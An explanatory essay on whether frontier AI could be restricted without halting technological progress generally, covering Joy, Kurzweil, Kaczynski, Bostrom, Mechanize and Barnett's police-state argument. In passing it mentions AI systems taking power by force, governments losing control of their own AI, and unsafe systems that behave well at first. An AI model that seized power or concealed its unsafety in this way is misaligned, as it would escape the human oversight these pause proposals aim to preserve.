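# Restricting one dangerous technology without halting technological progress in general

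## The question and where it came from

Relinquishment is a decision not to develop, or to stop developing, a technology that people could build. The question is whether a society can relinquish one dangerous technology, such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI), while continuing to develop others. Some writers say it can, while others say technologies depend on one another so heavily that a limit on one can last only if it extends to many others.

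The answer largely determines how much society would give up by limiting AI. If the limit applies only to AI, society loses the benefits of one technology, though these may be large. If the limit has to extend to chipmaking, software research and the sciences that use computers, the loss approaches that of halting technological progress in general, which few people would accept, even among those who fear AI. People who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about restricting it because they have different expectations of how far the restriction would spread.

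Calls for limits have become more concrete since March 2023. That month, more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (Kahn 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, arguing that the public needs more information while the world considers slowing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems at a given time. Three months later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, took up a proposal by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI under which laboratories would adopt common limits, and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and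 monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. As written, these proposals would cover only the most capable AI systems. The dispute is over whether a lasting limit could stay that narrow.

### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

The argument took its present shape in 2000. That April, Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a cover story in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology*. All three worried him because of self-replication, since something that copies itself can do damage far out of proportion to the amount released. In *Promise and Peril*, a reply published that October, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) summarized the sequence of dangers Joy foresaw: college laboratories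 would soon be able to make designer pathogens, self-replicating molecular-scale machines would follow some decades later, and then would come robots more intelligent than people and not reliably friendly.

Joy's remedy was relinquishment, but accounts differ on how much Joy wanted to give up. According to the editorial note introducing Kurzweil's reply, the proposal was to end research on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil himself describes it as giving up "broad fields such as nanotechnology". A ban on self-replicating machines would be much narrower than a ban on nanotechnology, and most of Kurzweil's criticism applies only to the broader ban.

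Kurzweil took Joy's fears seriously. He wrote that he had helped to bring these dangers to Joy's attention and had often defended their plausibility against sceptics. He disagreed about how broadly to relinquish technology, and had already said so in the summer, when *Wired* printed responses from 85 readers. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a forum post that reproduced some of them, quotes Kurzweil as saying that any disagreement was over "the granularity of relinquishment that is both feasible and desirable". The novelist Vernor Vinge liked the word "granularity" but cautioned that kinds of relinquishment that require "nonrelinquished enforcement" are probably bad. He did not elaborate, but he seems to have meant bans that work only if the enforcer keeps what everyone else has given up.

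The October reply laid out three levels at which a society might relinquish technology:

- **All technology.** Kurzweil assigned this position to Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and called it neither desirable nor feasible, while granting Kaczynski's point that the benefits and dangers of technology are deeply entangled.
- **Whole fields**, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil judged this untenable too, since many separate projects with different aims were all pushing towards smaller devices.
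- **Specific designs or capabilities** inside a field that continues. Kurzweil called this "fine-grained" relinquishment and supported it. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would refrain from building physical things able to replicate in a natural environment.

Both of the broader levels are forms of broad relinquishment, and once they were set aside, the argument was about where to draw a line. Not everyone accepted those terms. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange of letters in *Technology Review*, Kurzweil and Michael Dertouzos, of the MIT Laboratory for Computer Science, both rejected Joy's proposal, but Dertouzos did so because people have been so poor at judging where technologies are heading. That objection counts against early relinquishment at any level, since singling out one narrow design as the dangerous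 one also requires a forecast.

A ban on frontier AI does not fit neatly on Kurzweil's scale. It would be much narrower than a ban on computing and somewhat narrower than a ban on AI, but far broader than a ban on a single design. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, records some agreement on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models above some size, for example those using more training computation than GPT-4, while smaller models would remain legal or be reviewed by a regulator. Such a rule is a targeted restriction, a legal or agreed limit on one class of technology that leaves the rest free to develop. Kurzweil evidently considered it too broad. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023), he explained that he had not signed the March letter because he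 wanted the signers' safety concerns met "in a more tailored way".

### How developers build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, the network works through a very large collection of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance each time it makes mistakes. Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, and a later stage, reinforcement learning, teaches it skills such as solving science problems, writing code and acting as a helpful assistant. Acquiring the data, staff and computing power to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

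Inference is the computation that runs a model after training, whenever somebody gives it a task. It used to matter mainly for cost, but it now also affects what a model can do, because a model given more computation can work through more intermediate steps before it answers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated hacking exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A rule that covers only training therefore misses part of what makes a system capable.

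Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting the arithmetic operations it takes, such as additions and multiplications. Each operation is one FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report* on the legal blog Inside Privacy. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second without a break would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would need a little under four months.

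This arithmetic makes it attractive to set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which the authorities monitor or forbid a training run. A developer can't assemble ten thousand specialised chips by accident, or easily hide them. But a threshold works only to the extent that computation predicts capability. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, took the figure as bad news for international agreements that depend on checking computation.

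### Two kinds of dependence

People on both sides say that technologies "depend on one another", and the phrase runs together two relations that work quite differently.

AI depends on shared inputs, which are the materials, machines, skills and knowledge that both restricted and permitted technologies need. Frontier AI needs advanced chips, data centres, electricity and people who know how to program the chips, and so do many harmless activities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors looking for a forbidden training run would have to inspect the rest as well, or at least be able to tell from the outside that it was being used for something else. The stock of chips also keeps growing, with new AI computing capacity doubling every nine months,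 according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Conversely, other fields may come to need AI. In his 2023 letter, Kurzweil named medicine, education and renewable energy as fields with a great deal to gain from it. Biologists already use it. Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using large language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. This doesn't establish that biologists need AI, since the figure may include some who only had a chatbot tidy up an abstract.

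Enforcing a restriction on one technology can affect others that use the same inputs. A government that wants to stop one use of chips may have to monitor, license or ration chips for every use. Fields that rely on AI can be slowed even if the law restricts only AI. Medical research, for example, would stay legal but go more slowly than it otherwise would have. These two problems need different remedies. Inspectors who can distinguish forbidden uses of a chip from permitted ones would ease the first, but they would not help a laboratory that has lost its best research tool. The laboratory needs a substitute, perhaps a weaker or more specialised model that the law still allows.

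Whether a law can restrict one dangerous technology without halting others may depend on how it is drafted. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a variety of tasks. It includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, because researchers can adapt such models to many problems in biology. A ban that used this definition would therefore cover AlphaFold 3 as well as chatbots. A ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would cover only models that needed more than that much computation to train.

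A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, is one that people use across most of the economy and that makes other inventions possible. The term differs from "general-purpose AI", which refers to the range of tasks a program can perform. If frontier AI is already a general-purpose technology, or is becoming one, many fields will come to rely on it, and a ban will be more disruptive each year it is delayed.

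### What "feasible" can mean

Kurzweil asked which level of relinquishment was both feasible and desirable, and people have since used "feasible" to mean at least three different things. A limit is technically enforceable if someone can detect violations and stop them. It is politically attainable if the governments that matter would adopt it. It is sustainable if it would hold for decades, despite changes of government, cheaper chips and better training methods.

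A limit can pass one of these tests and fail another. Governments might all sign a treaty that nobody can check. A compute threshold might be easy to police but never win a majority in any legislature. Or it might pass and work well for ten years, then fail because a modest data centre could by then do what once took a huge one. Kurzweil's short letter of 2023 raises two of the three problems without separating them. His complaint that "more powerful than GPT-4" is too vague a criterion concerns enforcement, since inspectors can't apply a standard that nobody has defined. His complaint that those who pause may fall far behind those who refuse concerns politics, and a sharper definition would not answer it. Astral Codex Ten reports that the debaters of 2023 also disagreed about whether a pause was possible, and some of that disagreement may have arisen because they meant different things by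 "possible".

The length of the pause matters just as much. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay that draws on past cases of halted technologies, notes that most of its historical evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years. This evidence is useful for judging a pause of a century, but much less so for one of a thousand years. According to the essay, Matthew Barnett, a critic of long AI pauses, accepts that regulation within existing institutions might hold AI back for 50 years but doubts that it could do so for a thousand. The essay and Barnett therefore disagree less about the shorter period than their conclusions suggest.

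Shared inputs mostly affect enforcement. Other fields' reliance on AI matters more for whether a ban can pass and last, because every hospital or company that loses something by the ban has a reason to oppose it, even after it becomes law.

### Four views

Kaczynski held that modern technology is a single system and that people therefore cannot discard the bad parts and keep the good ones. Matthew Barnett argues that a ban on AI would have to widen to last, and would probably eventually require a worldwide police state. AI Impacts replies that regulation has stopped progress in individual industries before while the rest of society carried on, and that the same could happen to AI. Kurzweil would give up only narrow, specific dangerous technologies and let every field, including AI, continue.

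## The view that technology cannot be given up in parts

The best-known argument that people must either keep modern technology as a whole or reject it as a whole is in Ted Kaczynski's 35,000-word manifesto. Between 1978 and 1995 Kaczynski killed three people and wounded 23 by mailing bombs to scientists and to leaders in the technology industries. In 1995 he sent the manifesto to two newspapers and threatened to step up the killings unless they printed it. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Ole Martin Moen (2019) thought it right to examine the manifesto's ideas despite the way they had spread, because they were already famous and academic philosophers had hardly criticised them.

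### The steps of the argument

Kaczynski (1995), in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, never set the argument out in one place, but a reader can assemble it from his numbered paragraphs:

1. Modern technologies depend on one another so closely that they form a single system.
2. Removing one technology therefore damages others, and the people who relied on them want it back.
3. Even where the removal does little damage, the science and industry behind the technology remain, so somebody will eventually rebuild it.
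4. A society that wants to be rid of the harmful parts for good must therefore reject the whole.

In paragraph 121, Kaczynski gives modern medicine as an example of mutual dependence. Medical research draws on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science. Advanced treatment also needs expensive equipment, which only a rich society with advancing technology can supply. He concludes that medicine cannot progress much without "the whole technological system and everything that goes with it".

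People also come to depend on technologies that were once optional. Kaczynski wrote that the car began as an option, but cities then changed until most people lived too far from their work and shops to walk and needed a car or a bus. He asked readers to imagine society losing its computers to show how much it had come to depend on them in the same way.

He argued that a forbidden technology comes back because laws, institutions and ethical codes all change or break down sooner or later, whereas technical advances last as long as the civilisation that made them. If a society managed to forbid the genetic engineering of humans, "the technology would remain waiting" until the ban lapsed. He expected campaigners to relax after a victory while the scientists went on working.

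Kaczynski applied similar reasoning to revolutionaries who might be tempted to keep some technology for a good purpose, such as social justice. To enforce social justice, they would need central organisation, which requires fast transport and communications, and the industries that supply them. He concluded that anyone who keeps some technology ends up keeping most of it. He even thought it would be easier to overthrow the whole system than to restrain one segment of it permanently, because few people would make the great sacrifices for a regulation that people make for a revolution.

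Stephen Hayward, quoted in Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023), traces much of this to the French thinker Jacques Ellul, with whom Kaczynski corresponded. Ellul's main work on the subject appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. According to *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter of the book *Technique and Control*, Ellul used "technique" to mean any rational method for reaching a goal as efficiently as possible, so the term covers bureaucracies and advertising campaigns as well as machines such as looms. Techniques in one field lead to advances in others. The joint-stock company, for example, was a financial innovation that led to advances in manufacturing and transport.

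Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, summarises Ellul's thesis as the claim that technique as a whole has outgrown human control, even if people can govern individual technologies. Kaczynski would not have accepted that people can govern them individually. Ellul also described long periods in which society held technique back. Guilds forbade their members to use available innovations, and the Christian Church judged new methods by religious criteria. Technique spread quickly only after those institutions weakened. Matlack acknowledges in The New Atlantis that many critics have called Ellul a fatalist, but Ellul never became an anti-technology radical.

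### Why all-or-nothing does not mean nothing

Even if technologies were as tightly bound together as Kaczynski believed, it would follow only that society must keep all of them or give them all up. Kurzweil used the same premise to defend continued progress. In his October 2000 reply to Joy, he quoted most of paragraph 121, crediting it to an unnamed observer before identifying him as Kaczynski. He disagreed with Kaczynski about "the relative balance" of benefits and risks. But he must have accepted the premise only within limits, because he thought engineers could forgo self-replicating machines and continue with the rest of nanotechnology.

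Moen argues that Kaczynski's preference for giving up all technology over keeping all of it depends on ethical assumptions he never stated. Kaczynski counted the harms of technology and left out the benefits, although average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. He admitted that people in pre-industrial societies were powerless against disease, but answered that they could accept the risk stoically. Moen asks why people in industrial societies couldn't be equally stoical about pollution or bureaucracy. Kaczynski offered only one difference, which was that natural misfortunes are nobody's fault, while technological ones are imposed by other people. That might matter for assigning blame, but it has little bearing on which life is better.

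In the manifesto, Kaczynski also held total rejection to a much easier standard than partial restriction. He dismissed laws against single technologies because no law could give permanent protection. Yet he accepted that industrial society might grow back after his revolution, and said there was no use worrying about events 500 or 1,000 years away. By that standard, a 500-year ban on one technology would also be a success.

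Rejecting all technology would also be harder to carry out than banning one, because whatever makes a single ban hard to coordinate would be a greater obstacle to a total ban. Moen points out that the revolutionaries would presumably have to burn every advanced library and destroy every computer containing scientific articles. They would also need to shut down industry in all countries together, since by Kaczynski's own reasoning any country that kept its technology would gain an advantage over the rest.

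### Dependence is uneven

Kaczynski's example of medicine shows that a person who wants medicine must keep many other things. It does not show that nobody can remove a harmful technology without losing the good ones, because he would also have had to show that the good ones need the harmful one. Chemistry depends much less on medicine than medicine does on chemistry. A society that gave up surgery would lose a great deal, but its chemists and programmers could continue their work, although their health would be somewhat worse.

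Removing a technology harms whatever depends on it, directly or through other technologies. Nearly everything in a modern economy depends on electricity, and the same is increasingly true of computing. Many other technologies have few others that depend on them. Kaczynski listed what a refrigerator requires: factory-made parts, a reliable supply of power, generators, copper wire and a suitable gas. If refrigerators vanished, food would spoil and clinics would struggle to store vaccines, but the power station and the wire mill would still run because they don't depend on refrigerators.

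Substitutes reduce the damage further, because a technology often needs a function that several devices can perform. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of computers, which need switching components but can use relays, vacuum tubes or transistors. Petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary for lamps, so a ban on whaling no longer deprives anyone of lighting.

Kaczynski himself distinguished small-scale technology, which a village can maintain without outside help, from technology that depends on large organisations. After the Roman Empire fell, its aqueducts decayed and nobody rebuilt them, but village craftsmen could still build water wheels and smiths could still make steel by Roman methods. He used this example to argue that technology can regress, but it also shows that a society can lose its most complex technologies and keep many simpler ones.

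Dependence on a technology can grow, as it did with the car. One that little else relies on today may support half the economy in thirty years. Sandberg connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people are rarely aware of a technology when they could influence it most. A technology is therefore likely to be easiest to give up when the evidence against it is thin and opponents of a ban can reasonably ask for more.

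Removing one technology wrecks others in a few cases, but not in general. The claim that a banned technology will come back is harder to dismiss. A technology that can be given up with little disruption may also be easy to rebuild, because everything it depends on stays in legal use. A country that banned refrigerators would still have the wire, gas and power stations needed to make and run them.

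### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) generalized the idea that technologies arrive sooner or later. His technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

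The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular devices, so a ban on helicopters would not refute it if people could still fly some other way. It also covers only "important" and "basic" capabilities. EA Forum's short reference entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, omits those words and refers to all the capabilities that physics allows. Sandberg explains why such a broad version can't be strictly true. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, while a civilisation has finite time and resources, so there must be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He considers this objection uninteresting, since the relevant issue is whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability that somebody wanted.

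Bostrom described two ways a neglected capability might arrive. Researchers might reach it through work aimed at something else, or general improvements in instruments and understanding might make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort would be enough. Both are reasons to expect a targeted restriction to become harder to maintain as the permitted fields advance.

If the conjecture is true, a society can permanently go without an important capability only if it stops developing technology in general, so no targeted restriction could be permanent while progress continued elsewhere. This is the closest Bostrom's paper comes to Kaczynski's conclusion, and it does not rely on the claim that the absence of one technology would damage others. But Bostrom lists, as one way the conjecture might be false, a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues. A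 permanent targeted ban would be such a case, so citing the conjecture to prove that permanent bans are impossible assumes the point in dispute.

The evidence for this view consists largely of ideas that succeeded after a long wait. Sandberg mentions Charles Babbage, who began designing mechanical calculators in the 1820s. Builders had completed most of one by 1991. Such examples are suggestive but biased, because an idea counts as an example only once somebody has built it. Babbage's case also shows how slow completion can be, since Sandberg notes that the machining precision of Babbage's day would probably have been good enough.

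The conjecture leaves a good deal open:

- **Timing.** It sets no date. A restriction that held for five centuries and then failed would be consistent with it.
- **Order.** Bostrom allowed that people might obtain some capabilities sooner by funding one line of research over another. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks that the reverse order would have spared the Americas their great epidemics.
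- **Who obtains the capability.** One laboratory under international inspection would satisfy the conjecture as well as a thousand companies would.
- **Use.** Bostrom wrote that people might obtain a capability and never use it.

Bostrom's claim is compatible with a world that waits to build advanced AI until it has better safeguards. For somebody worried about advanced AI, when it arrives and what safeguards exist by then may matter more than whether it eventually arrives.

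### Mechanize's case for a fixed course

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil (2025) make a stronger claim in *The future of AI is already written*, published in October by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Bostrom left the order of development open, but they argue that it is mostly fixed, because each invention depends on earlier ones and appears soon after those are in place.

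They first cite simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton thought independent multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

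These cases are good evidence that one inventor's refusal makes little difference. If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. They are much weaker evidence about bans, because Hall and Héroult both worked where their research was legal and success could make them rich, and Bell and Gray were competing for a patent. Better evidence about bans would come from cases in which many governments tried to forbid a line of work.

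Barnett and colleagues also compare civilisations that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached the Americas in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve the problems a society faces.

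The authors concede that some restrictions have worked, which they explain by arguing that a technology is easy to constrain when good substitutes exist at a similar price. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal, oil, gas and dams. The authors expect restrictions to fail when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and they put AI in that class because it could raise productivity almost everywhere. Even in such cases, they accept that delay or regulation may be possible.

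### Replies to Mechanize

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago disputes the claim of convergence using one of its own examples, the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago finds this unconvincing because a wheelbarrow needs none. He adds that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs. He also mentions an astronomical computer that the Greeks built in the second century BC, which no one matched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD.

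Examples like these refute the claim that a society always adopts a useful technology soon after it becomes possible. They are weaker evidence that a society can restrict one on purpose, because no authority had banned the wheel. Drago also concedes that the wheel eventually came into general use in Mexico. A society can neglect a technology for a very long time when no rival uses it, but may not be able to continue once a rival that uses it arrives.

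Drago's other main objection is that the theory can't be tested, because its defenders can call any technology that is invented early decisive and any that nobody develops unimportant. This is a fair complaint about the word "inevitable" when no date is attached. It applies less to the claim about quick, overwhelming advantages, which one could test by judging the size of the advantage before seeing whether the ban held. Human cloning shows that this judgment can be difficult. Barnett and colleagues explain the absence of cloned people by saying that the benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive, but a commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the essay replied that copies of great mathematicians would probably be an immense advantage.

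Drago's best example may be renewable energy. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels on price, but governments and investors funded solar and wind power anyway, and it became competitive. Barnett and colleagues accept that a technology with good substitutes is easy to constrain. Drago's example suggests that people can deliberately create those substitutes, making possible a restriction that would have failed earlier. It is uncertain whether anything could substitute for highly capable AI in this way, since its appeal is that it can do so many different things.

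Others object that single decisions at a few critical moments determine the course of history, and with it the course of technology, in ways nobody could have predicted. In September 1983 Soviet early-warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack, and may have prevented a nuclear war. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on LessWrong, criticises an argument of this kind for leaning towards voluntarism, the view that the will of powerful individuals directs history more than impersonal forces do. Petrov's case shows that one person's judgement can matter enormously, but it is weak evidence about invention, because the missiles had existed for decades and his decision affected whether anybody used them.

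In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Jan Kulveit makes a different objection, that the theory treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. Humanity has been poorly coordinated throughout the historical record. If better institutions or better tools for reaching agreement changed that, humanity could choose which technologies to pursue, and its past failures would be a poor guide. The logic is sound, but Kulveit offers only a general impression that coordination is increasing. He also sees a race between people building such tools and people automating human labour, and doesn't claim to know who will win.

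Even if an outcome is inevitable, when and how it comes about still matters. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts a good deal of technological determinism, but it answers the image of the stream by pointing out that much of the world's water is nowhere near the lowest ground, and some has stayed frozen for over a million years. It also compares how British rule ended in different countries. Independence was coming to all of them, but Canada and Australia gained it gradually, while in India the change displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A commenter on Kulveit's post made the same point with the example of a car travelling at 60 miles an hour, which will stop whether the driver brakes or hits a wall.

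Matthew Barnett also replied in that discussion, arguing that faster AI development could save billions of lives through medical advances and that a pause would not meaningfully reduce the chance of AI systems taking power by force. He would not need to argue that delay is harmful or useless if it were impossible. Mechanize's essay likewise presents hastening automation as a real choice. If a company can speed up automation, it is hard to see why governments couldn't delay it.

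After these replies, the determinists still have a strong case on two points. One person or company that abstains will rarely prevent an invention when many others have the means and the motive. A government also has to keep enforcing a ban after it passes, because the knowledge and industry that made the technology possible usually remain, and some people may have more to gain from breaking the ban each year. Moen, who rejects Kaczynski's conclusion, agrees that groups face pressure to adopt new technologies before anyone can regulate them properly, and that nobody can predict the effects well. These are reasons to expect a targeted restriction to need constant work, and perhaps to fail in the end, but they don't show that it must fail within a period that people now alive would care about, or that other technologies must be given up along with it.

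A technology is easier to restrict when it requires things that nobody wants for other purposes. Sandberg calls it lucky that nuclear weapons need rare materials, which states must refine at great expense in facilities unsuited to anything else. If household ingredients could start a chain reaction, inspectors would have almost nothing distinctive to look for.

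## The view that a lasting ban on AI would have to widen

Developing frontier AI currently takes thousands of specialised chips working together, so inspectors would know what to look for, as they do with nuclear weapons. Matthew Barnett grants that this could let governments hold AI back for a while. But he argues that computing will become so cheap that people could eventually train advanced AI on equipment they own for other reasons. Governments would then have to control that equipment and watch its owners, or let the ban fail.

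Barnett argued that a lasting ban on AI would have to widen in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay for the debate that Astral Codex Ten described. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He put the chance that society would impose one at between 10% and 50%. His argument does not cover brief pauses, and he was unsure whether one would do more good than harm.

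### The reward for breaking a ban

Advanced AI, as Barnett defined it, could do nearly all human intellectual work cheaply. A country that built it while others held back would in effect gain an enormous new workforce. Barnett thought it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. A lasting ban would therefore need every capable country to join and stay in. He thought this would probably take a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused.

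Barnett compared the problem to tax havens. Governments share an interest in keeping taxes on capital reasonably high, but any one of them can attract capital by charging less. They have tried several times to end tax havens, without success. Advanced AI would be worth far more to a country than becoming a tax haven, so he expected the temptation to defect to be stronger.

Dangerous AI differs from tax havens in two ways. A country can become a tax haven by changing its laws, but it can't train frontier AI without chips, which other countries may refuse to sell. And a tax haven harms only other countries, whereas a country that built dangerous AI might also destroy itself. For this reason, a commenter on the essay thought biological weapons were a closer comparison, and added that dictators would not want to lose power to a superintelligence (an AI substantially better than people at all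 cognitive tasks). Barnett answered that governments keep burning fossil fuels despite acknowledging the risks, and that one defector would be enough. He also doubted that everyone would ever agree AI was too dangerous, because even an unsafe system might behave well at first.

A government's incentive to break a ban on AI depends partly on what it believes. A government that expected to lose control of its own AI would have little reason to build it, even if the technology could make a country that kept control very rich.

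### From data centres to personal computers

The second half of Barnett's argument concerns companies and individuals. He began with the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, so human-level intelligence evidently doesn't require a data centre. Using the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of how much computation the brain performs, Barnett reckoned that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP. In 2023 he put the cost of that computation at around $1 million.

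A thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second could do 10^24 operations in less than 12 days. Many companies and some individuals could afford that. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than a hundred times as much computation.

The $1 million estimate covers only the computation and assumes that developers will find training methods as efficient as human learning, so nobody could have bought human-level AI for that amount in 2023. When a commenter pointed out this assumption, Barnett replied that methods only had to keep improving during the ban. He also considered the objection that evolution had already done much of the brain's training, but thought the human genome was too small to store much of it. His figure is best read as a guess about how efficient training will eventually become, not a prediction of when.

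Once somebody has trained such a system, others can copy it, so a single successful training run could supply the whole world with AI. Barnett contrasted this with human cloning, which he thought might cost tens of millions of dollars per person. Somebody who defied a ban would have to pay that again for every clone.

### The hardware calculation

Barnett wrote that the price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. He imagined an international ban that made computer hardware 1,000% more expensive to produce, and said continued progress might bring costs back to their old level in about a decade.

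A 1,000% rise makes a price eleven times what it was. To cancel the rise, prices must halve about 3.46 times, because log₂(11) ≈ 3.46. That takes about seven years if prices halve every two years, and a little over ten if they halve every three. In general, cancelling a rise to *k* times the old price takes *h* × log₂(*k*) years, where *h* is the number of years prices take to halve.

Fixed barriers are weak because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the price. If the authorities doubled the price from 11 to 22 times the original, they would gain only one more halving period, or two to three years. The table shows how long an elevenfold price would last at different rates of progress, and how high the price would have to be to last 50 years.

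| Prices halve every | An elevenfold price lasts | Price needed to last 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7 years | 34 million times the original |
| 2.5 years | 9 years | 1 million times |
| 3 years | 10 years | 100,000 times |
| 10 years | 35 years | 32 times |
| 20 years | 69 years | 6 times |

At the rates Barnett used, offsetting half a century of falling prices would require making computers 100,000 times more expensive, which would amount to abolishing them. If prices halved only every ten or twenty years, a severe but imaginable rise would be enough.

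The result therefore depends heavily on Barnett's assumption that chips keep improving at the historical rate during the ban. This is odd in his example, where the ban falls on the hardware itself, because chipmakers that had to charge eleven times as much would sell far fewer chips and have less to spend on research. Barnett also assumed that the authorities would set the barrier once and never raise it. They would have to double it every two to three years just to keep the real cost of computing constant.

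Barnett also treated price as the main obstacle to an illegal training run, but under a rule against large clusters of chips, a company with the money for ten thousand chips might still be unable to buy them without somebody noticing. That obstacle disappears only when a few chips are enough for the run. For the computing power of ten thousand chips to cost what one costs now, prices would have to halve about 13 times, which would take between 27 and 40 years at his rates. Better training methods would shorten the wait. This suggests that inspectors who watched only data centres could do their job for longer than the elevenfold example implies, but not indefinitely.

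Astral Codex Ten similarly estimated that a total stop might delay AI by a few decades. After that, governments would have to ban computing altogether, restrict people to ever older machines, or accept that somebody will build AI. Barnett made much the same point in a reply to commenters. He thought an effective taboo on AI would also have to cover many things that people now consider harmless, such as video game chips, which share their underlying technology with AI.

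Nora Belrose noticed that most pause proposals leave chip research alone, because so many products need chips. A ban that leaves chip research free will become harder to enforce every year, but extending it to chip research would hold back much more than AI.

### The police state

Barnett concluded that a worldwide police state was plausibly the only way to keep AI paused for more than a few decades, though he called this conclusion uncertain. The state would have to police research as well as hardware, because researchers can improve training methods with small experiments and publish them online. Stopping that work would mean suppressing what most people regard as free speech.

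He didn't accuse supporters of a pause of wanting this. He agreed that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was weak. He also feared that the damage would outlast the ban. He wrote that East and West Germany had similar political cultures before their division, but that decades after reunification eastern voters were still more likely to choose socialist politicians.

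### The general form of the argument

Four years earlier, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom had described how a similar ban on a different technology might spread. He asked readers to suppose that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The American government might first try to keep the discovery secret by closing university physics departments. But dismissed physicists would work out the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. The government might then confiscate glass and batteries. To make sure that nobody had hidden any, it would need informants, frequent raids on homes and constant digital monitoring.

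The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation Bostrom meant something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than half for over a decade.

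Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, he argued, general protection would require far stronger policing within countries and far stronger global government. On Barnett's argument, a lasting ban on AI would need both. As long as advanced AI is expensive, the main difficulty is getting states to abstain, which is a task for global government. Once it is cheap, individuals can build it too, and the police would have to stop them.

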